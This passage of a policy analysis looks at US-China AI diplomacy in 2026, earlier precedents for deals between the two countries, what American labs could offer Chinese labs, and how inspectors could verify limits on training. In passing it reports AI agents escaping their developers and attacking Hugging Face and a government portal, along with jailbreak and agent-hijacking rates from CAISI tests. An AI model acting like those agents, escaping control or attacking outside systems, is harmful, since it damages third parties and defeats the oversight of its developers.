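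### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for a US-China deal on AI is probably the hacking agreement that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced on 25 September 2015. Each promised that his government would not carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to benefit its own companies. The agreement did not ban spying on governments. Beijing agreed under pressure. The US had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in May 2014, and by August 2015 American officials were telling reporters that they were preparing sanctions. Xi sent his security chief to Washington to negotiate a few weeks before his own visit.

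*Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the security company FireEye, covered 72 hacking groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It found that the number of networks these groups had compromised fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the deal, though most people who cite these figures credit the agreement. It suspected several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking and pressure from the US government. Xi's campaign against corruption may also have stopped officers from hacking for private clients. Some of the decline may not have been real, because FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, and the hackers may have become better at hiding. CrowdStrike, a competitor of FireEye, reported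 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies within three weeks of the deal, starting the day after it was announced.

The truce did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement, though he said attacks had fallen dramatically after 2015. A month later, US prosecutors charged two men with acting in association with China's Ministry of State Security to steal data from technology companies. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing had less to lose by offending Washington.

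This is evidence of cheating, but it also shows that Chinese behaviour can change for a year or two when the US asks for something narrow and threatens a penalty. An AI agreement would be harder to police. A hacked company can call in investigators, who can often identify the hackers. If a Chinese lab secretly trained a model larger than an agreement allowed, no victim would find evidence on its own network, so an AI deal would need checks that the hacking deal didn't need.

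Other Chinese promises have had mixed results. During the same 2015 visit, Xi said China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but by 2018 American officials reported Chinese missiles there. Beijing called its deployments defensive. In the January 2020 trade deal, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that it bought only 58% of the total it had committed to, although the pandemic disrupted trade then.

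China did better on fentanyl. In May 2019, at the United States' request, it put all fentanyl-type drugs under legal control, and direct shipments of finished fentanyl to the US fell sharply. Traffickers switched to selling the ingredients to Mexican gangs. Beijing had done what it promised, but the promise covered too little to stop the trade. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if, for example, it limited the size of training runs and developers found another way to build equally dangerous models.

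### Talks that Beijing suspended

China's readiness to talk has depended heavily on the wider relationship, especially on Taiwan. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island, Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and other issues. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. That spring, China turned down a meeting between Austin and its new defence minister, Li Shangfu. Washington would not lift the sanctions it had imposed on Li in 2018.

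Beijing agreed to restore military contacts when Xi met President Biden in California in November 2023, and the two countries' top generals spoke the following month. The refusals were therefore temporary, but they came during a crisis, when the two militaries most needed to talk. If Beijing treated an AI incident channel the same way, it might fail to answer just when an American official needed to explain that an attack was an accident.

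The Biden-Xi meeting also led to the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the first between the two governments devoted to AI. Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic and gave the Senate testimony on its ownership test, helped lead the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The delegations issued no joint statement, and the governments held no second round. Beijing was willing to talk, but it used the meeting to object to the chip controls, which the American delegation had not come to negotiate.

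Two months later, on 17 July 2024, China's Foreign Ministry announced that it had suspended nuclear arms control talks with the US because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The talks had begun only the previous November. The suspension suggests that AI safety may be hard to keep separate from other disputes, since Beijing was prepared to halt the nuclear talks to make a point about Taiwan even though nuclear war would be a disaster for both countries.

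Yet on 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts. China gave up little, since there is no sign that it planned to let a machine launch its missiles, and neither side accepted any inspection. The statement shows that Beijing will make a joint commitment on AI while refusing to discuss warhead numbers, at least if the commitment requires it to give up little.

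### The 2026 talks

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists improved communication about AI risks among the results of the first two summits, along with new bodies for trade and investment and an extended trade truce. In May, Bessent promised an AI safety protocol, but the governments did not hold their first session on AI until the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington.

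Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held that session during trade talks in New York, according to China's state broadcaster (央视新闻, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Bessent then told CNBC that the two countries had agreed on a hotline for AI safety incidents and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026). Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time.

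After the summit, the governments announced the SI Dialogue and the incident channel (for the American announcement, see The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Nobody explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

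The channel can't work without the missing definition. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Chan suggested a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An American lab might have to report its agents' escapes fairly often under Triolo's threshold, but most of the incidents so far would probably not meet Chan's.

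Working out a definition might also be a good test of whether Beijing is negotiating seriously, since it requires detailed work but no strategic sacrifice. Liu Chong of CICIR, a think tank tied to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries develop a shared vocabulary of risk. They need one partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An American engineer may take "AI safety" to mean preventing a model from resisting shutdown, while a Chinese official may also mean preventing foreign hacking or political dissent. Without shared definitions, the two countries would find it hard to report incidents to each other.

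In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. This went further than a hotline, which is useful only after something has gone wrong. Gilad Abiri made a similar proposal in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece for the Chinese business publication Caixin (财新网). He argued that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

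### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Beijing went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting even though Washington had given it a good excuse to cancel. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The US had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When a reporter asked whether that agreement would affect the summit, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive groups in AI but said the two sides were still in contact about the meeting (曾 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

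Xi nevertheless went to the airport on 18 November to welcome Trump. At their meeting the next day he called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Beijing had broken off talks in 2022 and 2024 because of disputes over Taiwan, but it did not do so over chips in 2026, perhaps because it had more to gain from talking. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, thought China needed Trump's goodwill to stop further export controls. That motive may be more dependable than fear of runaway AI for as long as Washington controls something Beijing wants.

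On 20 November Bessent announced that the leaders had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement would cover much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement released after the talks included it. China's published account mentioned human control of AI in general but no specific limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech outlet volny.centrum.cz.

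Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A strict rule on human control could therefore require Beijing to give something up, whereas the 2024 statement required it to give up almost nothing. How much Beijing would give up depends on the rule's details, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that the governments have not said which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough. If one officer can approve a whole campaign and leave the individual strikes to machines, the two militaries might not have to change their plans.

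On the same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a surprise because he had argued that regulation would help China win, but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The next session of the SI Dialogue was due on 27 November, according to a single report, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's *United Daily News*. The report said that both governments had confirmed the date. It remains unconfirmed whether the session took place or produced anything. The only confirmed session was in September, and the dialogue's known result is an agreement to set up a channel that still has no public definition of an incident.

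Chris McGuire, who worked at the National Security Council before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He told a panel that cooperation is harder because China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees the talks as a way to build confidence and help each government understand the risks, according to VOA.

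Chan is also pessimistic about a treaty, which he called "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But he thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead. If both men are right, a longer lead would make Washington more comfortable negotiating. It would make Beijing more willing to negotiate only if Chinese leaders gave up hope of catching up, and they might instead become more afraid of what the US would do with its advantage.

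### Why Beijing doubts American promises

Chinese officials can ask whether the US would keep its word, the same question American critics usually ask about China. In a 1982 communiqué, Washington said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. It has kept selling arms, and argues that its intention depended on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. Beijing regards the sales as a broken promise, and stopped nuclear talks over them in 2024.

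China was also a party to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Trump pulled the US out in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. An AI agreement would probably last longer than one presidency, so a Chinese negotiator has to consider that the next president could withdraw from it too.

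Recent technology disputes give Beijing more reasons to doubt Washington. On 12 May 2025 the two countries announced a trade truce in Geneva, and the next day the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate American export rules. China accused Washington of undermining the truce. The US has also changed its position on which chips Nvidia can sell to China. It blocked the H20 in April 2025, announced in July that it would allow sales again, and by December was willing to allow sales of the more powerful H200. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he would be fine with selling China no chips at all, KJZZ reported.

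None of this excuses Chinese violations, but it makes Beijing's caution a poor guide to its intentions. A government that wanted a deal but distrusted the US would be just as cautious as one that didn't want a deal. It also affects what a good offer would look like, because China would find it hard to trust a promise of future chip licences that one official could revoke. But if the US shipped the chips up front, it would struggle to get them back if China cheated.

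### How seriously China takes AI risk

Chinese leaders often speak about the dangers of AI. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver can't confidently press the accelerator without working brakes. Xi told a Politburo study session that April that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. An official AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, lists loss of human control as a danger. Chen, the state security minister, has also published a warning.

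These statements are easy to make, and some have an obvious diplomatic purpose. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on the state-run economic news site 中国经济网, says the new dialogue should improve risk assessment and the handling of emergencies. But it also argues that technology and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation and hold back the AI industry in both countries. Beijing can be worried about AI and also use that worry to argue against chip controls.

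China's domestic rules are better evidence, because they burden Chinese companies. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard sets out how to test a model. It lists 31 risks and requires the model to refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions in a test bank. But most of the risks concern content, such as violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A model could pass this test and still be able to escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon.

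In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed voluntary commitments to test their models for dangers and be more open about safety. Their practice has been much weaker. By one count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs published safety evaluations. That count may be out of date, and a lab can test a model without publishing the results, but outsiders can't check unpublished tests.

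The best-known test of a Chinese model's safeguards comes from CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. DeepSeek's agents were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss as bias, even though CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls and so has an interest in making Chinese models look bad. DeepSeek has since replaced the model, which is a better reason for caution about the results.

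The poor safeguards may reflect Beijing's priorities as of 2025 more than a lack of ability. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. Beijing requires companies to control political content, and they have evidently put work into it. The 700 model reviews that Graylin described show that regulators can hold up a release. If Beijing decided to make its labs test for dangerous abilities, it could probably do so faster than Washington, where even simple safety bills have trouble passing.

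Better safeguards would also be less useful in China than in the US. Most leading Chinese labs have released open-weight models, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards with further training. For these models, safeguards matter less than whether the developer checks for dangerous abilities before release and withholds the model if it finds them.

Chinese officials can reasonably reply that the worst known incidents have been American. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Australia later said one of them had breached a government health data portal. No comparable escape from a Chinese lab is publicly known. This could mean Chinese agents are safer or less capable, or that Chinese labs haven't noticed or disclosed such incidents. The Hugging Face attack became public because the victim, the developer and outside investigators all reported on it. Without similar reporting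 in China, Beijing might have nothing to share through the incident channel, even if it intended to be honest.

### Which version of the objection survives

Beijing is willing to talk about AI. It has done so with both the Biden and Trump administrations, and it went ahead with the Shenzhen summit despite new chip controls. But it has broken off talks in anger before, and a dispute over Taiwan could easily lead it to do so again. An incident channel would be more reliable if Washington and Beijing agreed in advance to keep it open during other disputes, but they have not announced such an agreement.

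So far, the record best supports the claim that Beijing will talk but not concede. Since 2024, China has publicly agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, to exchange views on AI, and to set up a channel for incidents. None of these agreements required it to delay a model or admit inspectors. Bessent could fairly say that two years of AI diplomacy have not slowed any Chinese lab.

They haven't slowed an American lab either. The US has offered no reduction in chip controls in return for Chinese restraint, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that American labs must keep their lead. Beijing has not made a large concession for nothing, but hardly any government would. We can't tell from this record whether Beijing would accept a fair exchange.

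Rubio is partly right to expect cheating. The hacking agreement and the 2020 trade deal are good reasons not to trust a deal just because China signed it, and an AI agreement would be harder to monitor than either. But the hacking agreement may have reduced theft for a year or two before China broke it, and Beijing kept its promise on fentanyl. Beijing seems more likely to comply when the promise is narrow, others can see a violation, and it would lose something if caught.

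Someone who thinks Beijing is likely to cheat can still support the incident channel, because the US would lose little if China stopped answering. They can also refuse a joint pause until the US can detect violations.

Some of the uncertainty should shrink fairly soon. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The view that Beijing only talks will look weaker if the governments publish a definition of an incident or if China puts the military AI agreement in writing. The next large American arms sale to Taiwan would be a better test. Such sales were enough to stop the nuclear talks in 2024, so if the AI dialogue continued after one, that would suggest Beijing now values the dialogue for more than its effect on the trade dispute.

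## What to offer and how to check compliance

Beijing has so far accepted AI commitments that require little of it, and Washington has offered it little in exchange. A lab that wants to know whether more is possible could start with small offers and ask for something in return each time. That way, it could see how Chinese labs respond before giving up anything vital.

The table ranks seven offers by how much the American side would give up, from least to most. The order is approximate, since a careless research project could give up more than a small joint test.

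| Offer | Can a lab make it alone? | What to ask in return |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary of risk | Yes | Chinese labs use the same terms in their own safety reports |
| Incident reports | Yes, after a legal and security review | Equally detailed reports of Chinese incidents |
| Evaluation methods | Yes, except for tests involving weapons or hacking | Test results for Chinese models before release |
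| Safety research | Partly, since export rules cover some technical details | Unpublished findings from Chinese engineers |
| Joint tests | Only on models that are already public | The same access to a Chinese model of similar ability |
| Matched limits on training | No | The same limit, open to inspection |
| Relaxed chip controls | No, it can only lobby for them | Verified limits that are already in force |

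### What the cheaper offers could leak

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines how joint safety research could hurt a participating country. The work might advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, or help the rival more than it helps that country. It might expose non-AI secrets, such as weak points in a power grid. A hostile partner could also hide a backdoor in shared software.

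Bucknall and colleagues think shared protocols and research on verification carry less of this risk than shared computing infrastructure and evaluations. They judged the risks without measuring them, and did not compare the benefits. Siddiqui and one of his co-authors work at the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists and so has an interest in showing that cooperation can be safe.

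A shared vocabulary leaks almost nothing, because it only records what both sides already know. It would help the official incident channel, which still has no public definition of an incident. Chinese and American developers have already signed the same text once, at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when the Chinese lab Zhipu joined OpenAI, Anthropic and others in promising to publish safety frameworks. The main danger is that one side writes the definitions to suit itself. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese companies have pushed favourable standards through the UN's telecoms agency, and trade rules then allowed China to justify imposing those standards on foreign firms. They consider this an exception, but it is a reason for engineers to start with narrow terms, such as what counts as an agent leaving its test environment.

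Incident reports are more useful, and they benefit the sender even if the other side shares none. If a Chinese lab reads how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face and avoids a similar accident, Americans are safer too. A lab can report in two stages to avoid helping anyone defeat a safeguard. It can first describe what the system did and what harm followed, then share the technical details once developers have fixed the flaw. If Chinese labs never report anything, the American lab can stop after the first stage.

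Evaluation methods differ in how much they reveal. A test for false or biased answers reveals little, but a test of whether a model can help build a pathogen reveals what the testers think a weapon-maker needs to know, and gives a developer who wants that ability a score to improve. The techniques testers use to get the best performance from a model can also be valuable in themselves. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

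A lab could therefore share the software that runs the tests and keep the dangerous questions secret. Sharing the software would often reveal nothing new, because the British government's testing software, Inspect, is already public. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early experiments with sealed test environments, which would let a Chinese lab test its model on questions it never sees. In return, it is worth asking the Chinese lab for its test results before it releases a model, since it cannot recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous.

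Joint safety research is harder to control, because safety and capability often improve together. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This makes models less likely to give harmful answers, but also much more useful. Research on verification has less of this problem, because verification checks a claim that a developer has already made. Checking whether a developer trained a model on the dataset it named reveals less than finding out what data it used.

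A lab that refused all such contact would be more restrictive than American universities. US and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. A frontier lab's unpublished research is more sensitive than a university paper, so the comparison supports joint work on publishable topics rather than open access to the lab's methods.

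Joint tests involve the most exposure of the five smaller offers. The US and UK safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024, but their countries were allies. A rival that gets inside the model or the testing system could steal from it or tamper with it. The two sides could start instead with an open-weight model, which anyone can already download. They could also test software that monitors an AI agent and stops it when it misbehaves. Bucknall and colleagues think testing this software avoids the main risks of testing the models themselves.

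### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States could tell the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons, partly because the first ones were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Bucknall and colleagues take this point from a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who criticised Anthropic's paper on 2028. Ding argues that more complex safety devices are harder to share because engineers have to work together closely to pass on what they know, which requires trust.

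The same distinction is useful for AI. A lab could explain in a few pages that it has a second model review every command its agent issues, and describe the kinds of failure this catches. Chinese engineers could build their own version without seeing the lab's code. Helping them make it work well would take months of contact and would probably reveal a lot about how the agent itself works.

The United States treated China differently. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's test site as a private citizen, and specialists there told him they wanted the locks. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) writes that Agnew supported the request but could not persuade the US government. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues at Los Alamos thought Russia might have helped China with the locks.

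They had no proof of this. If they were right, the refusal did not keep the technology from China, and the United States lost a chance to influence how China controlled its weapons. An AI lab that withholds a safety method should likewise ask whether Chinese researchers could find it elsewhere. Withholding it achieves little if they could, but the case for caution is stronger if they could not and the method also makes models more capable.

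### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

The closest precedent for technical cooperation between American and Chinese AI labs is an exchange programme between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories. It formally began in July 1994, when State Department official Robert Einhorn asked the Energy Department to establish scientific contacts, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998). Prindle managed the China programmes at Sandia, one of the American laboratories involved.

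There was a lot to gain on safety. Hecker, who then directed Los Alamos, suspected that an accident setting off the conventional explosive at one point in a Chinese warhead could cause a nuclear explosion. When he visited China's weapons academy in October 1994, he found its scientists candid and learned more about the Chinese programme than Americans had ever been told. But the academy tested a nuclear device that week, and he found out only later. According to a history of the tests by Hui Zhang of Harvard, the device helped China to develop more advanced warheads. Friendliness from a rival's scientists is therefore poor evidence that its programme is slowing down.

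Hecker wanted to start with basic science to build trust, then move on to weapons safety. The State Department instead limited the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and officials from six parts of the government oversaw it. The joint projects started in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for guarding and tracking nuclear materials. Hecker complains that Los Alamos lost its ties with the Chinese weapons scientists because of these limits, but they also reduced the opportunities for secrets to leak.

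The programme collapsed after a congressional investigation led by Representative Christopher Cox. The committee began by examining Loral and Hughes, two American satellite companies that had used Chinese rockets. Loral later settled export charges for $14 million, and Hughes paid $32 million. Making a rocket more reliable protects the satellite it carries but also helps anyone building a ballistic missile. This is probably the most relevant part of the affair for an AI lab, because helping a Chinese developer make its agents more reliable could raise the same dual-use question.

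The committee then turned to nuclear espionage. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an American submarine-launched warhead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, the committee publicly reported in May 1999 that China had stolen secrets about the W88 and six other warheads. The FBI investigated Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information but never with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count.

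An intelligence panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying and thought this had probably sped up parts of its weapons programme, though it doubted that China had copied American warheads directly. The panel still urged the government to assess the value of contacts between the laboratories, including their safety benefits, before ending them.

None of this shows that the exchanges leaked the secrets. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) maintains that elaborate controls were in place from the start. Hecker adds that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. Both laboratories took part in the exchanges and were blamed for them, so they had reason to defend the programme. But the dates support their case, because the CIA received the informant's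 evidence two years before the joint projects began. The dates don't rule out leaks through the informal visits, which had been going on since the 1970s.

Attempts to revive the exchanges failed over the wording of a letter. In 2004 a Chinese general asked Washington to state in writing that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". The Bush administration was willing to say that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial. Hecker learned that the general and his colleagues felt humiliated because many Chinese people had believed the Cox report and concluded that China's famous weapons scientists were thieves.

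AI labs would start with more distrust, since Anthropic and US agencies already accuse Chinese developers of copying American models. A lab could prepare for the next scandal by recording what it shared, who approved it and what it learned in return. It could then show Congress what the United States had gained, which the nuclear laboratories struggled to do. It might also arrange some of the work through universities, since the Chinese weapons academy kept meeting American academics after it cut off the government laboratories.

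### What Track 2 dialogues have produced

American AI labs have used unofficial meetings too. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts, including some from Tsinghua University, in Geneva in July and October 2023. The meetings covered AI risks and possible technical cooperation but produced no public agreement. The American lab staff met mainly with Chinese academics and policy experts rather than the engineers who build China's best models.

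At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, scientists including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed several red lines for AI. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, and none should carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own. In Venice that September, participants called for research on verification, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they asked governments to agree on red lines that others could check.

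These statements show that leading Chinese and Western scientists can describe the danger in the same words. They do not bind any company, and it is hard to identify a training run that a lab changed because of them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the red line on cyberattacks did not oblige anyone to respond. The dialogues have been most useful for finding topics that both sides are willing to work on. Verification is the best example, because Bucknall and colleagues also consider it one of the safer areas for joint research.

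A lab can improve on this record by sending people who run its training and security, and by asking to meet their Chinese counterparts. It should also decide whether they are going as scientists or as envoys. Before Hecker's 1994 visit, the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia advised him that he could deal with the weapons academy as a scientist or with the military authorities as an official, with "no mixing". The academy's director could approve visits by foreign scientists and private companies himself, but he needed permission from above for visits involving foreign officials. Chinese AI labs may have less freedom today than the academy had then. Even so, an engineer who brings American diplomatic demands will probably get less time to discuss technical matters.

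### Matched limits and chips

The two offers that require the largest concessions would matter most to Beijing. One is a matched limit, under which both countries might agree that nobody would train a model using more than a set amount of computing power for six months. This would reveal little technology, but the United States would lose part of its lead if China cheated. A lab can't arrange the limit itself, because antitrust law makes a pact between companies risky and no company can inspect a Chinese data centre.

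Anthropic has said it would pause if its rivals verifiably did the same, but no system yet exists to verify that they had. Such a system would not be enough on its own if Amodei was correct when he told ChinaTalk that rival powers would stop only if there were very strong evidence of danger.

The United States and the Soviet Union once both stopped nuclear testing without a treaty. In March 1958, Moscow said it would stop its tests if Washington and London did the same while they negotiated a ban. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how the halt took effect seven months later, after many hurried tests, and held for nearly three years. Doubts about detecting secret tests strained the halt, as did domestic pressure to resume testing. An AI limit announced months in advance could produce a similar rush, with labs starting their biggest training runs before the deadline. To avoid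 that, the limit could count computing power used from the day the talks began.

The United States should offer relaxed chip controls last because it could not take the chips back. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reliable checks on how customers use exported chips could replace bans on whole countries. Nvidia could then sell more chips, and Washington could still block military uses. If the checks worked, this would be a real concession that gave up less security than selling chips without them.

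Washington could also let Chinese firms rent chips in data centres outside China, where the owner could cut them off if Beijing broke the agreement. This would reverse the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access. Beijing might not be interested, since it turned down the H200 partly to protect its own chipmakers and is unlikely to want its labs to depend on computers that Americans could switch off. But a limited rental scheme would be a low-risk way to find out how much Chinese leaders want American computing power.

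### How inspectors would check a limit on training

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, which gives inspectors something physical to look for. Baker and colleagues consider rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Such rules would let inspectors ignore most universities and small companies.

Each country would first declare its large computing sites and the number and type of chips at each. Governments could do this now, and satellite images and electricity records would help others confirm the list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from military sites and other computing facilities, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets.

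Inspectors would then count the chips. They could visit a site, check serial numbers and compare the totals with factory and import records. This needs access more than new technology, but the records for China are incomplete because smugglers have brought in so many chips. A Chinese company that declared smuggled chips would be admitting to buying them illegally, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips already in the country. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to hide them even if they intended to obey the training limit.

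Tracking software on the chips could help with the count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes using security features in modern AI chips to report their location and use, but describes this as too limited to be more than a supplement.

Checking what the chips are doing is the hardest step. In one method, the developer saves copies of its model at intervals during training. Inspectors randomly pick a stretch of training between two copies and repeat it on a separate computer that both countries have secured. If the result matches the later copy, the developer probably trained the model as it said. The inspectors then add up the computing power needed for all the declared work and compare it with the site's electricity use. If the site used much more electricity than that work needed, that would suggest it was also running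 something secret.

This method is not ready. A developer might design data to fool the partial repeat, and inspectors don't yet have tamper-proof equipment or good enough estimates of how much power a given job should use. Devices that intercept data passing between chips and security features built into the chips could each provide a separate check. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around all the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their report was a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, and it is more convincing as a list of unsolved problems than as evidence that researchers will solve them.

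The equipment must also protect each lab's secrets. No American lab will let a Chinese inspector copy its model, and Chinese labs will feel the same way about American inspectors. The computer that repeats the training would ideally report only whether the developer's claim was true. Each side would also worry that the other had built a backdoor into the equipment, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment in public and paying people who find flaws.

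The last source of evidence is people. Inspectors can interview engineers, staff can report violations in secret, and intelligence agencies can look for hidden projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that interviews and whistleblowing need no new technology, so any near-term agreement would have to rely heavily on them.

It is much less clear how well they would work in China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes that governments would sign a strict agreement only if people were widely worried about AI, and that some of those people would then report violations. But even a worried Chinese engineer might stay silent, because telling foreign inspectors about a secret data centre could send her to prison for espionage. The agreement would have to make such reports legal and provide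 a channel that her employer could not monitor. Even then, she might not come forward unless another country had promised to take in her family. American staff would also need protection from their employers.

### Ten checks and one hidden site

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If ten independent checks each have a 20% chance of catching a violation, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The chance that at least one catches it is therefore about 89%.

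The checks have to be independent for this to work. Suppose half of all violations are hidden too well for any check to find, and each check has a 40% chance of catching each of the others. Each check still catches 20% of violations on average, but ten checks together now catch only about 50%. Interviews and whistleblower reports could easily fail together, because both depend on whether the same few employees stay loyal.

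More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags an honest country 2% of the time, ten checks will produce at least one false alarm in 18% of inspections. The agreement would need a calm way to settle such cases, since either government could use a false alarm as an excuse to withdraw.

The 89% figure assumes that all ten checks cover the site where the training happens. Suppose eight of them work only at sites China has declared, for example because they measure electricity or repeat part of a training run there. If China trained the forbidden model at an undeclared site, only whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could catch it, and the chance of detection would fall to 36%. If all ten checks worked only at declared sites, the chance would be zero. Adding equipment at declared sites would not raise the chance in either case.

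Counting chips makes a hidden site harder to build, but it can't rule one out. If inspectors estimated that China had a million advanced chips, with a 5% margin of error, 50,000 could be missing without raising suspicion. China could spread them over several buildings.

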